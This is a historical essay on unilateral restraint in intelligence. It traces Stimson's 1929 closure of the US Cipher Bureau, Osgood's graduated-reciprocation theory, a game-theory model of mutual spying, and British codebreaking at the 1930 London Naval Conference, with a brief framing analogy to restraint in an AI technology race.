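# Unilateral Restraint in Intelligence, from the 1929 Black Chamber Closure to PPD-28

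## What it means for one state to limit its own spying

In late 1929 US Secretary of State Henry Stimson closed the Cipher Bureau, the New York office where Herbert Yardley and his staff had spent a decade breaking other governments' codes. The NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) recounts the decision and Stimson's belief that governments owe one another good faith. In January 2014 President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), published as the White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014). It restricted American signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting communications and other electronic signals, and extended privacy safeguards to foreigners. Neither man first obtained a promise that any other government would do the same. A leading power in artificial intelligence now faces a similar choice about whether to refrain from stealing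 its rivals' technology before they agree not to steal its own.

### Restraint, treaties and tacit bargains

Unilateral restraint is a limit a state places on its own conduct without a prior agreement that others will do the same. Another state reciprocates if it adopts a comparable limit in response, and exploits the restraint if it continues or does more and gains from the first state's limit. A rival that never learns of the limit can still gain from it without having decided how to respond.

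In a treaty, by contrast, each party gives something up in exchange for the others' commitments. No treaty limits spying this way. Kapp (2007), in *Spying for Peace*, a University of Chicago master's paper, found international rules on the treatment of captured spies, such as the right to a trial in wartime, but none on what a state may spy on.

In a tacit bargain, each side abstains without a signed agreement because it expects the other to keep abstaining. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), took the American and Soviet pause in nuclear testing as his example. Neither government had rights of inspection, but both had probably stopped, and each would probably have resumed if the other did. Schelling thought one side could open such a bargain by restraining itself first, in "a proposal embodied in unilateral action", and continuing only for as long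 as the other matched it. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models something similar in espionage, where a government leaves foreign agents alone until their activity passes a threshold both sides tacitly accept.

A state that lacks the means to spy, or never wanted to, is not restraining itself. The law professor Jack Goldsmith argued in *Cybersecurity Treaties* (2011) that a state will get nothing in return for promising to forgo computer attacks that everyone knows it does not carry out. Real cases can be borderline. According to the NSA history, budget considerations were the likely reason for the 1929 closure, whatever part good faith played. The NSA's *Pre-1952 Historical Timeline* dates the Army's decision to form a new codebreaking service to 10 May 1929, more than five months before the bureau closed on 31 October.

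### Why secrecy makes spying a hard case

When a government stops building battleships, other states can see its idle shipyards. They have no similar way to see that it has stopped reading foreign telegrams, because successful reading leaves no trace. Kapp calls this the "dog that didn't bark" problem: a state that has caught no foreign spies cannot tell whether its rivals have stopped spying or become more careful.

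A state that wants credit for limiting its spying may find it hard to prove that it has. In *Thoughts on USG Candor to China on Cyber*, a Lawfare comment on American briefings to Chinese officials about cyber operations, Goldsmith wrote that he could think of no way for a country to demonstrate its limits other than letting the adversary have ongoing access to its networks.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states refuse that sort of access. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another wants assurance that it has not. Inspection must give the second state a good enough chance of catching a breach without revealing so much about the first state's forces that the second would do better to drop the deal and exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, so no deal is possible. *Better Monitoring and Better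 Spying* (2021) describes the same trade-off, in which information that helps a state monitor an agreement can also help it gain a military advantage.

A state can hardly prove that it has limited its spying without damaging its ability to spy later. To show that it had stopped reading a rival's messages, a codebreaking agency would have to reveal its target lists, intercept sites and methods, and it would need all of those intact if the rival turned out to be cheating.

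States also use spying to check on each other. Coe and Vaynman note that the most successful arms limits between the world wars covered only the construction of capital ships, the largest warships. They attribute this to governments being able to verify those limits by espionage, without inspectors. A state that stops spying on a rival therefore loses part of its ability to find out whether the rival has done the same.

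### Osgood's theory of the first step

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought one side could start anyway. His 1962 book about the nuclear arms race set out a proposal he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. The arms race itself made him optimistic. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported his argument that the great powers were geared to respond to each other's moves. One side's concession might therefore prompt the other to make one too, just as threats prompt counter-threats.

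The procedure begins when the government publicly announces a small step as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and explicitly invites the rival to respond in some form. The government then carries out the step. If the rival responds, the next step can be riskier; otherwise, the government still keeps making low-risk initiatives for a considerable time. The rules, quoted from Osgood's book in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), also require the initiatives to be sincere, since both allies and enemies would soon see through a pretence.

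According to Matthew Bunn's summary in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Osgood thought a step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger security, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. In Osgood's design, the state that goes first keeps its ability to retaliate. His 1980 version had ten criteria and, as Bidgood notes, placed much greater emphasis on protecting that state if the other side defects.

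The standard evidence comes from 1963, when President John F. Kennedy announced on 10 June a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to production of strategic bombers. The Soviet Union also agreed not to test in the atmosphere while the two governments negotiated what became the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Bunn also cites reciprocal reductions in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and production of nuclear material for weapons.

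It is less clear that the White House was following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book, and Bidgood points to entries for it in Kennedy's papers. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he did not hear of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous autumn had given both governments other reasons to reduce tensions. The steps also required little sacrifice, since neither side gave up any future option and both could go on testing underground.

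By that autumn the exchange had begun to stall. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose study Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, thought it had worked too well, because the Soviets began to offer initiatives of their own, which Washington then had to match or be seen to spoil the mood. Bidgood raises a different worry, taken from the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler, that GRIT has no way to keep a rival trustworthy once the stakes grow and cheating becomes more tempting.

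In 1963 Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Khrushchev did not have to take his word for it, because other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A pledge to limit spying is harder to check, since spying is meant to go undetected.

### The prisoner's dilemma, with numbers

The pessimistic view starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither acted selfishly. In the version given by the ACLU of Texas, part of an American civil-liberties organisation, two criminals are interrogated separately. Each serves two years if both confess and one year if both deny. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves three years. The ACLU compares this to two states that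 spy on each other. Both spend money and strain their diplomatic relations, and probably neither gains much advantage over the other in the long run.

Suppose that each round, which might be a year, a state gains 2 points if it spies and loses 3 if its rival does. Each cell below gives the first state's result, then the rival's.

| | Rival spies | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **First state spies** | −1, −1 | +2, −3 |
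| **First state refrains** | −3, +2 | 0, 0 |

Spying improves a state's result by 2, whatever its rival does. In a single round, therefore, both states spy and each ends at −1, though both would prefer 0. If one state then stops alone, its result falls from −1 to −3.

The calculation changes over many rounds. Suppose the rival sees the first round and then, with probability *p*, matches the restraint for *n* later rounds. Each of those rounds is worth 0 to the first state instead of −1, a gain of 1. If the rival does not match, the first state goes back to spying and has lost only the original 2. The expected gain from going first is then *p* × *n* − 2, which is positive when *p* × *n* exceeds 2. With ten later rounds, *p* has to exceed only 0.2, so on these numbers a government that saw one chance in four of a lasting response should go first.

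Secrecy lowers *p*, the probability that the rival will match the first state's restraint, because the rival may not believe the restraint is real. Suppose the rival would match with probability 0.5 if it believed that the first state had really stopped, and would never match otherwise. If it has a 90% chance of coming to believe this, *p* is 0.45 and going first leaves the first state clearly better off on average. If the chance is 30%, *p* falls to 0.15 and going first leaves it worse off on average, even though the rival is just as willing to reciprocate.

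A rival can also pretend to limit its spying. Over the ten later rounds, an honest rival gets 0. A rival that secretly keeps spying gets 2 a round until the first state catches it and resumes its own spying, then −1 a round. It comes out ahead if it stays hidden for at least four rounds, because it gains at least 8 and loses at most 6. Fear of losing the bargain therefore keeps a rival honest only if detection is fairly quick.

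Slow detection also hurts the first state directly. If it needs three rounds instead of one to discover that the rival never matched its restraint, it loses 6 instead of 2 in a failed attempt, and the probability of matching it needs to justify trying rises from 0.2 to about 0.43. Goldsmith saw the same weakness in proposed treaties on cyber attacks. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depends on credible retaliation, and a president whose advisers are "38 percent sure" who was responsible will find it hard to order retaliation.

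Kapp is even more pessimistic. He argues that states have no reason to believe others will suddenly give up a critical part of their security, and that interactions cannot be broken into smaller pieces to build confidence because a state either spies or it does not. This would make Osgood's small steps impossible, but it seems wrong, because a state can limit its spying by target, by method or by how it uses the results. PPD-28, for example, allowed bulk collection (gathering signals data in large quantities without selecting by target or search term) to continue but restricted its uses.

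The payoffs are open to more serious dispute. If a rival's spying reduced a state's payoff by only 1, mutual spying would leave each side at +1 and mutual restraint would make both worse off. Kapp takes a view close to this, arguing that espionage lets states verify each other's intentions, so a ban would breed distrust and miscalculation. An essay in Engelsberg Ideas calls the matter an open question, because a state that uncovers spies on its soil often cannot tell information-gathering from preparation for an attack. The harm probably varies a good deal with the kind of spying, which is a reason to judge each limit separately.

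Spying may also be worth less than 2. PPD-28 lists risks to the United States if its signals intelligence activities become public, including damage to relations with other governments and a loss of international trust in American firms. If a programme does a state more harm than good, the state gains by dropping it even if *p* is zero. The example assumes two equal states, but a leader and a follower have different things to lose. According to an article on AI verification in War on the Rocks, a race that might end in a durable monopoly may lack the parity on which some arms-control agreements have rested.

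Schelling's essay suggests how a state can raise *p*. Without a written agreement, he argued, a rival has to infer the proposal from the state's conduct, so that conduct must follow an easily recognised pattern. Simple, all-or-none limits hold up better than selective ones. Each American decision met half of this standard. Closing the Cipher Bureau was a simple limit, but outsiders could see little of it because the bureau had operated in disguise, as a company that compiled commercial codes. Obama published PPD-28, but the directive allowed six uses of data collected in bulk and had a classified annex.

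### Five questions for each case

Whether a limit led to reciprocity, to exploitation or to neither depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What did the state give up? The loss has to be something it could do and valued doing, or there was no restraint for anyone to answer.
2. Did it announce the limit? Osgood's method requires an announcement and an invitation, and a rival cannot deliberately match a limit it has never heard of.
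3. Could other governments check it? A published rule shows what an agency's orders are, which is weaker evidence than a view of what the agency does.
4. What did they do? A rival that was already cutting back for its own reasons has not reciprocated, and one that went on spying has exploited the restraint only if it gained from it.
5. What ended it? A state may resume because a rival took advantage, or because of a new threat or a change of government. It may also put another limit in place of the first. According to the White House's *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28*, the safeguards in an executive order of 7 October 2022 superseded those that PPD-28 had set for personal information.

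## The closing of the American Cipher Bureau in 1929

The Cipher Bureau began as MI-8, the codebreaking section of US Army intelligence in the First World War. Its head, Herbert Yardley, was a former State Department code clerk who had taught himself codebreaking on night shifts by working on his own government's telegrams. By November 1918 he had a staff of 151. When he returned from Europe in April 1919, the Army was dismantling the section, and he set about persuading his superiors to keep part of it in peacetime.

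*The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* (Hannah, 1981) quotes the proposal for a codebreaking office, which Yardley probably wrote. According to the proposal, such an office was "the cheapest, indeed the only, way" to keep up with what other governments were telling their diplomats, and this knowledge might decide between peace and war. Frank Polk, the acting Secretary of State, approved the plan on 17 May 1919, and Peyton March, the Army chief of staff, approved it two days later. The plan called for fifty civilians and $100,000 a year. The State Department would pay $40,000, and the War Department would pay the rest from funds that government auditors could not review.

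The bureau never reached that size. In its early days it seems to have had nine codebreakers and seven clerks, and its income ranged from $15,000 to $50,000 a year. Most of this came from the State Department because, as the NSA history explains, the Army had less interest in diplomatic messages and cut its share. From 1921 Military Intelligence paid a fixed $833.33 a month, while the State Department paid between $1,250 and $3,333. The State Department could therefore close the bureau by ending its payments.

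In the summer of 1919 Yardley moved his staff to a brownstone just off Fifth Avenue in New York. He later said he did so because the State Department could not legally spend the money in Washington and because Washington was full of spies. Hannah found no record confirming the legal obstacle. New York was also practical because several international cable companies operated there.

The staff received cash from a secret payroll and had no civil service status. If anyone asked about their work, they were to say they translated for the War Department. Yardley and a part-time linguist, Charles Mendelsohn, later set up a cover firm, the Code Compiling Company. Customers could visit its office without learning of the secure rooms behind it.

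The bureau needed copies of foreign telegrams. During the war, censorship laws had given the government access to everything the commercial companies carried. Afterwards the bureau relied on an informal arrangement with Western Union, Postal Telegraph and perhaps others. According to Johnson's (2004) review of David Kahn's biography *The Reader of Gentlemen's Mail*, Yardley charmed one cable executive into handing over copies of diplomatic traffic. The bureau sent its translations to Military Intelligence, which passed copies to the State Department.

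### The Japanese telegram of November 1921

In July 1919 Yardley promised to solve Japan's diplomatic code within a year or resign, although neither he nor anyone on his staff knew Japanese. He solved it within five months. He then hired a former missionary, the Reverend I. H. Correll, to help translate, and in February 1920 the bureau produced its first Japanese translation. Correll resigned that summer, disillusioned with espionage.

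The Bureau's work proved useful at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where the main naval powers negotiated limits on capital ships. Japan was holding out for seven tons of capital ships for every ten held by the United States or Britain. The Americans wanted a ratio of 5-5-3, which would give Japan six. On 28 November 1921 Tokyo telegraphed its delegation that it wished to avoid a clash, especially with the United States, and that the delegates could accept 5-5-3 if the other side pressed them.

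Yardley's bureau, then about fourteen people, received, decoded and translated the telegram on 2 December. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes now knew that Japan would agree if he kept pressing, and it did about a week later.

Historians have since questioned how much the telegram mattered. In *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, Ferris (2016) agrees that it helped the Americans force Japan to a lower ratio, and that naval officers on both sides thought the extra tonnage might decide a war between them. But he thinks Japan might have settled for 5-5-3 anyway, since the United States and Britain both demanded it and had strong bargaining positions. Without decrypts, the New York Times had guessed the lowest figure Japan would accept.

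The bureau was also much weaker against Britain, the other great naval power at the conference. It could rarely read anything beyond a British code meant only to keep routine matters from telegraph clerks, so Hughes learned almost nothing from the revealing telegrams in which the British delegation and London argued over British naval policy. Some translations of Japanese messages arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed, though the NSA history points out that these still helped officials judge whether the press reports were true.

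Ferris also doubts that the treaty was an American triumph. Japan was the weakest of the three naval powers and would have fallen much further behind if all three had kept building, while the United States scrapped more ships than anyone. Congress then paid for few new ones, so the real ratio slipped to almost 5-4-3. On this view, the decrypts probably helped Hughes get the deal he wanted, perhaps sooner or more surely, but he might well have got it without them. According to the NSA history, there is no other known case in which the bureau's work unambiguously affected policy or a negotiation.

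### Six people and few telegrams

A smaller budget for 1924 forced Yardley to dismiss more than half his staff. He kept two analysts, two clerks and a secretary, and the six of them moved to an office building on Vanderbilt Avenue. They had fewer and fewer messages to read, because the telegraph companies were increasingly reluctant to supply copies and radio interception yielded too little to make up the difference. By 1929, according to Johnson, the budget was a third of its 1921 level.

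The bureau may also have been falling behind technically. Kahn's biography faults Yardley for ignoring cipher machines, which the German and American navies were starting to adopt. NSA, however, concluded from the more than 200 documents released in its *Herbert O. Yardley Collection* that Yardley had used technology more aggressively than people had believed.

In the late 1920s the six still reported successes against Japanese, Chinese, Mexican, Nicaraguan and Peruvian systems. They gave American negotiators nothing for the 1927 naval conference at Geneva, partly because they could not intercept the relevant messages, but they supplied useful reports on Japanese policy in China. The United States thus had a working capability to give up in 1929, although a much smaller one than the bureau's reputation suggests.

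### Stimson hears of the bureau

Henry Stimson became Secretary of State on 28 March 1929 and learned of the bureau some weeks or months later. In 1946 he told McGeorge Bundy, who helped him write his memoirs, that the news came from Joseph Cotton, his deputy at the State Department. Stimson was shocked, and he and Cotton agreed at once that the work must stop. Bundy had a stenographic record of the 1946 conversation and described it in a letter now filed with the Armed Forces Security Agency's *Memorandum for Captain Dyer* (1951).

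The State Department ended its funding on 1 November 1929, but the bureau had in practice stopped work in June or July. In October the Army sent William Friedman, its leading codemaker, to New York to take charge of the files and move them to Washington.

Yardley and his five employees received three months' pay. Two of the analysts, Ruth Willson and Victor Weiskopf, turned down jobs with the Army's Signal Corps because they did not want to move to Washington. The Signal Corps also offered Yardley a temporary post at much lower pay. Hannah quotes the officials as expecting him to refuse, which would leave them free to rebuild "with no entanglements from the past". He did refuse, and in June 1930 he turned down another offer at half his New York salary.

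### Did Hoover give the order?

For two decades, even the government's codebreakers were unsure who had closed the bureau. By the early 1930s, Yardley believed that Stimson had acted on orders from President Herbert Hoover. His source was a woman journalist he never named, who had supposedly heard it from Hoover at the president's weekend retreat. Thomas Dewey, the governor of New York, later claimed that Stimson had admitted it and had sent Yardley a letter of apology.

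Friedman recorded Yardley's version in a 1942 history of Army codebreaking. A 1946 Army history gave it some support, on the grounds that Stimson might not have objected very strongly to decrypts in 1929, given how enthusiastically he relied on them as Secretary of War in the 1940s.

Stimson's memoir, *On Active Service in Peace and War* (1948), described the closure as his own decision. To confirm this, Friedman wrote in November 1950 to a wartime friend, William Bundy, who put the question to his brother McGeorge. McGeorge Bundy replied that Stimson might have acted after consulting Hoover, but that the initiative was Stimson's and he had always been proud of it. In *A Historical Note on the Closing of the "Black Chamber"* (1951), Friedman concluded that the memoir and the letter removed any doubt about who gave the order. He also asked that the correspondence not be made public for some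 years.

Bundy's letter is good evidence of what Stimson believed in 1946 but weaker evidence of what happened in 1929, because Bundy had not checked Stimson's memory against any other source. Bundy thought the closure came before Stimson began keeping a daily diary at the State Department, so he did not expect to find proof in the diary.

Hoover also attributed the closure to Stimson. NSA's *Herbert Hoover, the Black Chamber, and Food* quotes a letter of July 1954 in which the former president told a military historian, "I took no part in this matter", and added that running the State Department was Stimson's responsibility. Hoover mistakenly recalled that Stimson stopped the work because a code clerk had leaked it to the press. Yardley published his disclosures in 1931, well after the closure, and Hoover had probably confused the two events. Even so, both the president and the secretary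 said Stimson was responsible, while the case against Hoover rests on hearsay from Yardley and Dewey.

### Money and the Army's plans

The NSA history favours the budget as an explanation but cites no document showing that Stimson weighed the cost. The State Department's contribution was small, never more than about $40,000 a year and at times as little as $15,000. The Depression cannot explain the decision either, since the bureau had stopped work by July and the stock market did not crash until late October. However, years of cuts had left the bureau easy to close, with six employees, no civil service protection and little recent success to set against the new secretary's objections.

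The Army was already planning to move codebreaking from Military Intelligence to the Signal Corps, which until then had only compiled codes, when Stimson took office. The Army's first known letter about the transfer is dated 18 March 1929, ten days before he became Secretary of State. The Secretary of War approved the transfer on 4 April, and the change entered Army regulations on 10 May. Yardley's bureau would therefore have faced an upheaval under any Secretary of State. The writer Ladislas Farago credited the plan to Friedman, who gained most from it, but gave no source, and Hannah found no evidence for the claim.

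Hannah thinks it was probably a coincidence that the Army decided to transfer its codebreaking around the time Stimson withdrew the State Department's funding. The Army meant to rebuild its codebreaking for military needs, which explains why nobody tried hard to keep Yardley. But the Army had never paid for most of the diplomatic work and had limited interest in it, so the reading of foreign governments' telegrams depended on the State Department's money and stopped when Stimson withdrew it.

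Friedman and Hannah differ on how much American codebreaking stopped after the closure. Friedman insisted in his 1951 note that it had not died, because the Army's organisation carried on with what the War Department could afford. According to Hannah, the closure left the country unable to break foreign diplomatic codes, and the Army did not resume codebreaking until 1932, and only part-time. Friedman ran the Army's new service, so he had reason to stress its continuity. The two accounts are compatible if the Army kept an organisation and the old files but read no foreign messages for some years, in which case the United States gave up the intelligence but kept some of what it would need to start again.

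### Trust as a policy

Stimson never regretted the decision, which he explained by a rule he tried to follow in his personal life, that "the way to make men trustworthy is to trust them". In the memoir, he and Bundy described 1929 as a time when all nations were working for lasting peace. Friendly nations had sent their ambassadors to Washington, and he meant to deal with them as one gentleman deals with others.

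The rule is both a moral standard and a prediction that treating others as honest will make them more honest. Osgood later made a similar prediction, that a concession by one side would prompt one from the other. Stimson may have cared more about the standard, since a person can refuse to open other people's letters without expecting anyone to behave better.

Stimson did not think the rule held in all circumstances. Bundy pointed out more than once that codebreaking had later proved its value and that Stimson himself had taken great interest in it. Stimson answered that what a country does in war and what it does in peace are entirely different things. Bundy objected that Stimson had supported codebreaking as Secretary of War in 1940 and 1941, when the United States was still technically at peace. Stimson did not give way, and in 1946 he would concede only that if such work had to be done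 even in peacetime, the State Department should not be the one to do it.

Bundy found this unpersuasive, and it is hard to reconcile with an appeal to mutual trust, since an ambassador whose telegrams the Americans are reading has little reason to care which department employs the readers. But it describes the 1929 decision fairly well. Stimson cut off the codebreaking money from his own department, the one that dealt with ambassadors. He set no rule for the whole government, and the Army was free to go on developing its new service.

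Most retellings of the closure include the line "Gentlemen do not read each other's mail." According to the NSA history, Stimson said a version of it when he shut the bureau, and according to Johnson, he used it as he cut off the funds. But the memoir introduces the line with "as he later said", which places it after 1929. AZ Quotes, a quotation website, gives the memoir as the earliest known appearance and cites a 1988 Cryptologia article by Louis Kruh, which concluded that the words accurately expressed Stimson's feelings in 1929.

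Bundy's letter supports Kruh on the sentiment. He told his brother that a remark about reading other people's mail was typical of Stimson, who always came back to it when they argued about the closure. So the phrase was probably Stimson's own, not his co-author's invention. But no record from 1929 shows him saying it, so it is safer to treat it as a summary he gave of his reasons in old age than as the words he used to give the order.

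### A secret closure

Trust can presumably make people trustworthy only if they know they are being trusted. The ambassadors in Washington did not know, since they had no official notice that the Americans had been reading their telegrams, and nobody told them that this had stopped. Smithsonian magazine's *The Spy Who Exposed the Secrets of the Black Chamber* notes that the bureau did not officially exist until Yardley described it in his 1931 book.

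Stimson made a public appeal to good faith in the summer of 1929, when China and the Soviet Union came close to war over Manchuria while the bureau was winding down. He organised several governments to jointly invoke the Kellogg-Briand Pact, the recent treaty renouncing war, and ask both sides to honour it. The memoir presents this appeal and the closure as products of the same spirit. But Stimson closed the bureau without asking anything of anyone, whereas in the appeal he specified what he wanted done and by which states.

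Announcing the closure would have been damaging, because Stimson would have had to admit that the United States had spent ten years reading friendly governments' telegrams, using copies from American telegraph companies. Even after Yardley's book made the story public, the State Department denied any knowledge of his activities, and officials spread the claim that Stimson had never heard of the bureau. These denials also meant that the government could not claim credit for ending the spying.

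Japan may have learned of the codebreaking before Yardley's book appeared. A Japanese Foreign Office memorandum of June 1931 mentions a deal, apparently struck in 1930, in which Yardley sold the Japanese embassy in Washington copies of decrypted messages for $7,000. Johnson considers the memorandum authentic, while Kahn thought Japanese officials had made up the story to save face over the book. If the sale took place, Japan bought secrets from a dismissed employee rather than receiving an offer from the US government that it could accept or refuse.

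Yardley complained after the closure that other countries were unlikely to give up codebreaking just because the United States had. The closure was a poor test of his claim, because Washington never asked other countries to stop, including Britain, whose codebreakers had been reading American cables throughout the 1920s.

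## The 1930 London Naval Conference, where Britain read American cables

The closure was first tested less than three months after it became official. On 21 January 1930 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy opened a conference in London on limiting their navies. Stimson led the American delegation and reported to Washington by cable. British codebreakers read American cables, and Stimson no longer had a bureau that might have read British ones.

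### What Britain could read

The British had been reading American telegrams since before Yardley's bureau existed. *British Codebreaking and American Diplomatic Telegrams, 1914-1915* (Larsen, 2016) reports that British intelligence solved the American diplomatic codes during the First World War and read the traffic between Washington and its posts across Europe. After the war, the Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), Britain's codebreaking agency, continued this work. According to Ferris, it read the major codes of most great powers throughout the 1920s, mostly in real time.

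Codebreakers also need copies of the messages, so it mattered where a conference met. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, GC&CS could read Japanese and American codes but learned little, because Tokyo's key instructions to its delegates did not pass through London, and American officials were at home and had no need to telegraph their plans. In 1930 the visiting delegations all had to consult their governments from London, and Britain dominated the international cables. Even in normal times, about half of the important messages that British diplomatic codebreakers solved were to or from embassies in London.

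GC&CS made the conference its top priority and gave the solved messages a separate numbered series. Webster, in *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*, counts 397 of them. Ferris thinks GC&CS mastered the traffic of all four visiting delegations, but Webster says it had only partial success with American ciphers, leaving gaps that could make a message hard to interpret, and that the French and Italians sent many of their critical messages by diplomatic bag. Both agree that the British could read the Japanese codes almost completely. Webster's more cautious account of the American traffic is probably safer, but on either account Britain could follow much of what Stimson's delegation told Washington.

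### The US Navy's warning

The US Navy had its own codebreaking section, OP-20-G, which Stimson's decision did not affect. On 5 November 1929, five days after the Cipher Bureau officially closed, a Navy memorandum warned that Britain had built a very large codebreaking organisation during the war and probably still had one. If the American delegation cabled Washington in State Department codes, those codes would become "hopelessly compromised". OP-20-G offered a backup system for the most secret messages, but nobody accepted.

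The British also worried about the security of their own codes. During the talks before the conference, Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour prime minister, had been giving the Americans word-for-word copies of British diplomatic telegrams. Anyone who had a telegram's text and its coded version could use them to reconstruct the codebook. In September 1929 Foreign Office officials suspected that the US embassy had "scented a useful method of trying to break our ciphers", and they stopped the practice. According to their minutes, the explanation of the risk thoroughly scared MacDonald.

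By then Yardley's staff had stopped work, so the Foreign Office was guarding against American codebreaking after the State Department had given it up. This suggests that the British officials either had not heard about the closure or did not believe it.

### The cruiser dispute

The Washington treaty's 5-5-3 ratio held Japan to 60 per cent of American or British tonnage in capital ships. The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of smaller warships, and the three navies began competing in cruisers, which were used to attack and protect shipping. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to end this competition.

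In 1930 the Americans and British wanted to extend the 60 per cent ratio to smaller warships. Japan demanded 70 per cent. Its naval officers had long believed they needed at least that much to defeat the US Navy in the Pacific. They cared most about heavy cruisers, which carried 8-inch guns and might partly make up for Japan's shortage of battleships.

Britain and the United States also disagreed over heavy cruisers. The American delegation at first insisted on having 21. Britain preferred that the Americans have 15 but was willing to accept 18, with 15 for itself and 12 for Japan. If the Americans went above 18, Japan would want more than 12, Britain would then need more than 15, and the conference might collapse. But MacDonald had already conceded a great deal to President Hoover to get the conference started, so Britain was poorly placed to refuse American demands. It also had to avoid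 appearing to use Japan to resist them.

The compromise of 13 March 1930 gave each side something. The percentages compare Japanese with American tonnage.

| | Japan wanted | The United States wanted | The compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heavy cruisers** | 70% | 60%, with 21 American ships | 60% on paper, with 18 American ships, three of them delayed |
| **Light cruisers and destroyers** | 70% | 60% | 70% |
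| **Submarines** | 78,000 tons | 60% | Equal tonnage, at 52,500 tons each |

### How Craigie used the decrypts

Robert Craigie, Britain's chief negotiator, was also the main reader of GC&CS's decrypts during the conference. He first used them to find out what Japan would accept. The Japanese delegates avoided stating their position, preferring to let others make offers and then try to raise them. But they reported each conversation to Tokyo, and those reports showed which offers they thought acceptable. Craigie could also see that politicians in Tokyo had promised to back the civilian delegates. Once the delegates had secured the best terms they could, the government would sell the deal at home and make the admirals accept it.

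The Japanese delegation's civilian and naval members were hiding messages from each other and reporting to different superiors in separate codes. GC&CS read both sets of messages, although the naval ones took longer. Ferris writes that for several weeks the British understood the delegation's divisions better than either faction did.

Craigie then looked for terms that would let both governments claim success. Neither Washington nor London would formally give up 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, while Japan needed something close to 70. He proposed that the United States have 18 heavy cruisers but wait until the end of the treaty's term to start building the last three. Japan would accept 60 per cent in principle but have nearly 70 per cent in practice until the next conference.

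He privately suggested that the Japanese delegation fall back on this if its talks with the Americans reached deadlock, rather than putting it forward as a British plan. He pressed both sides to keep negotiating and turned down alternatives that Britain disliked. After each round he could read what the delegates told their governments and see how well his pressure was working. The Japanese telegrams are a better record of his conversations with that delegation than the accounts he left in British files.

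Senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador, Tsuneo Matsudaira, agreed on the compromise, and the Americans never suspected Craigie's part in it. On 14 March the Japanese delegation advised Tokyo that better terms would be hard to get. It pointed out that, in practice, Japan would keep about 70 per cent or more in heavy cruisers until the next conference, as Craigie had intended.

Ferris calls this GC&CS's main contribution to the conference. He thinks Craigie might have managed without the decrypts, since the solution was fairly obvious, but would have found it much harder. Codebreaking played no part in the American decision to drop from 21 heavy cruisers to 18. Linking particular decrypts to particular moves also involves some guesswork because, as Webster explains, the Foreign Office destroyed its officials' written comments on the decrypts.

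### Stimson acts on intelligence he had not seen

The compromise nearly collapsed at once. The Japanese naval delegates only now learned what their civilian colleagues had been negotiating, and they objected. On 14 March GC&CS also solved a telegram that the Japanese Admiralty had sent five weeks earlier. The Admiralty had written that if the British and Americans would not give way, Japan's best plan was to steer the talks towards a point where the three powers had little hope of agreeing. British officials feared that the Japanese navy would join forces with France, whose representative in Tokyo was encouraging Japan to hold out on submarines.

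The British told Stimson what they had concluded but not how they knew it. Stimson and MacDonald agreed privately that if Japan rejected the compromise, their two countries would sign a treaty without Japan. The Foreign Office told its ambassador in Tokyo to use his influence with the foreign minister, Kijuro Shidehara, and Stimson sent the same instructions to the American ambassador, William Castle. Stimson was now acting indirectly on intercepted messages, within months of closing his own codebreaking bureau.

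GC&CS was also reading Castle's telegrams. It quickly solved one in which he told Stimson that he preferred to work through Shidehara rather than approach the prime minister, much as the British ambassador did.

The decrypts probably changed little at this stage. The Japanese navy's opposition became public four days after GC&CS detected it. When the British urged Stimson to stir up the politicians in Tokyo, he replied that he had already done so and that it was Britain's turn. The ambassadors' pressure mostly irritated the Japanese, and Ferris thinks Shidehara would have acted the same way without it. The Japanese cabinet accepted the compromise on 1 April, and the delegates signed the treaty on 22 April.

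### What the closure cost the United States

When Yardley defended publishing his 1931 book, he warned that closing his bureau would damage American diplomacy at the London conference. Ferris concludes that it did not. The most useful messages were the private exchanges between small groups of Japanese officials in London and Tokyo, which travelled on cables between Europe and Asia that the United States could not intercept. Yardley's bureau could not have exposed Craigie's manoeuvre either, and Stimson would have learned nothing from British cables to Washington that the British were not already telling him in person.

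Even if the bureau had succeeded, its results would have had to reach Stimson in London to be useful. They would have gone in codes that the British could read, so Britain would have learned at once what the Americans had broken.

Britain therefore did not reciprocate, but it also gained very little from the closure. It had read American cables before 1929 and would have read the same ones in 1930 if Yardley had still been at work, because American codes were already weak and Britain controlled the cable lines. The State Department could have stopped reading other countries' telegrams and still accepted the Navy's offer to protect its own.

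The British did use their knowledge of the American position to persuade Washington to accept fewer cruisers than it first wanted. It is doubtful that this harmed the United States. Craigie believed his proposal was the only way to break the deadlock. Ferris thinks he was probably right, and that the result probably served American interests too. Britain scrapped more warships than its partners. Ferris finds that reading American traffic gave Britain few advantages over the United States.

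The decrypts may even have helped relations, since they showed that what the Japanese and Americans told the British about their talks was generally truthful. This made the British more confident in both countries' promises and was part of the reason they were more willing to trust Stimson.

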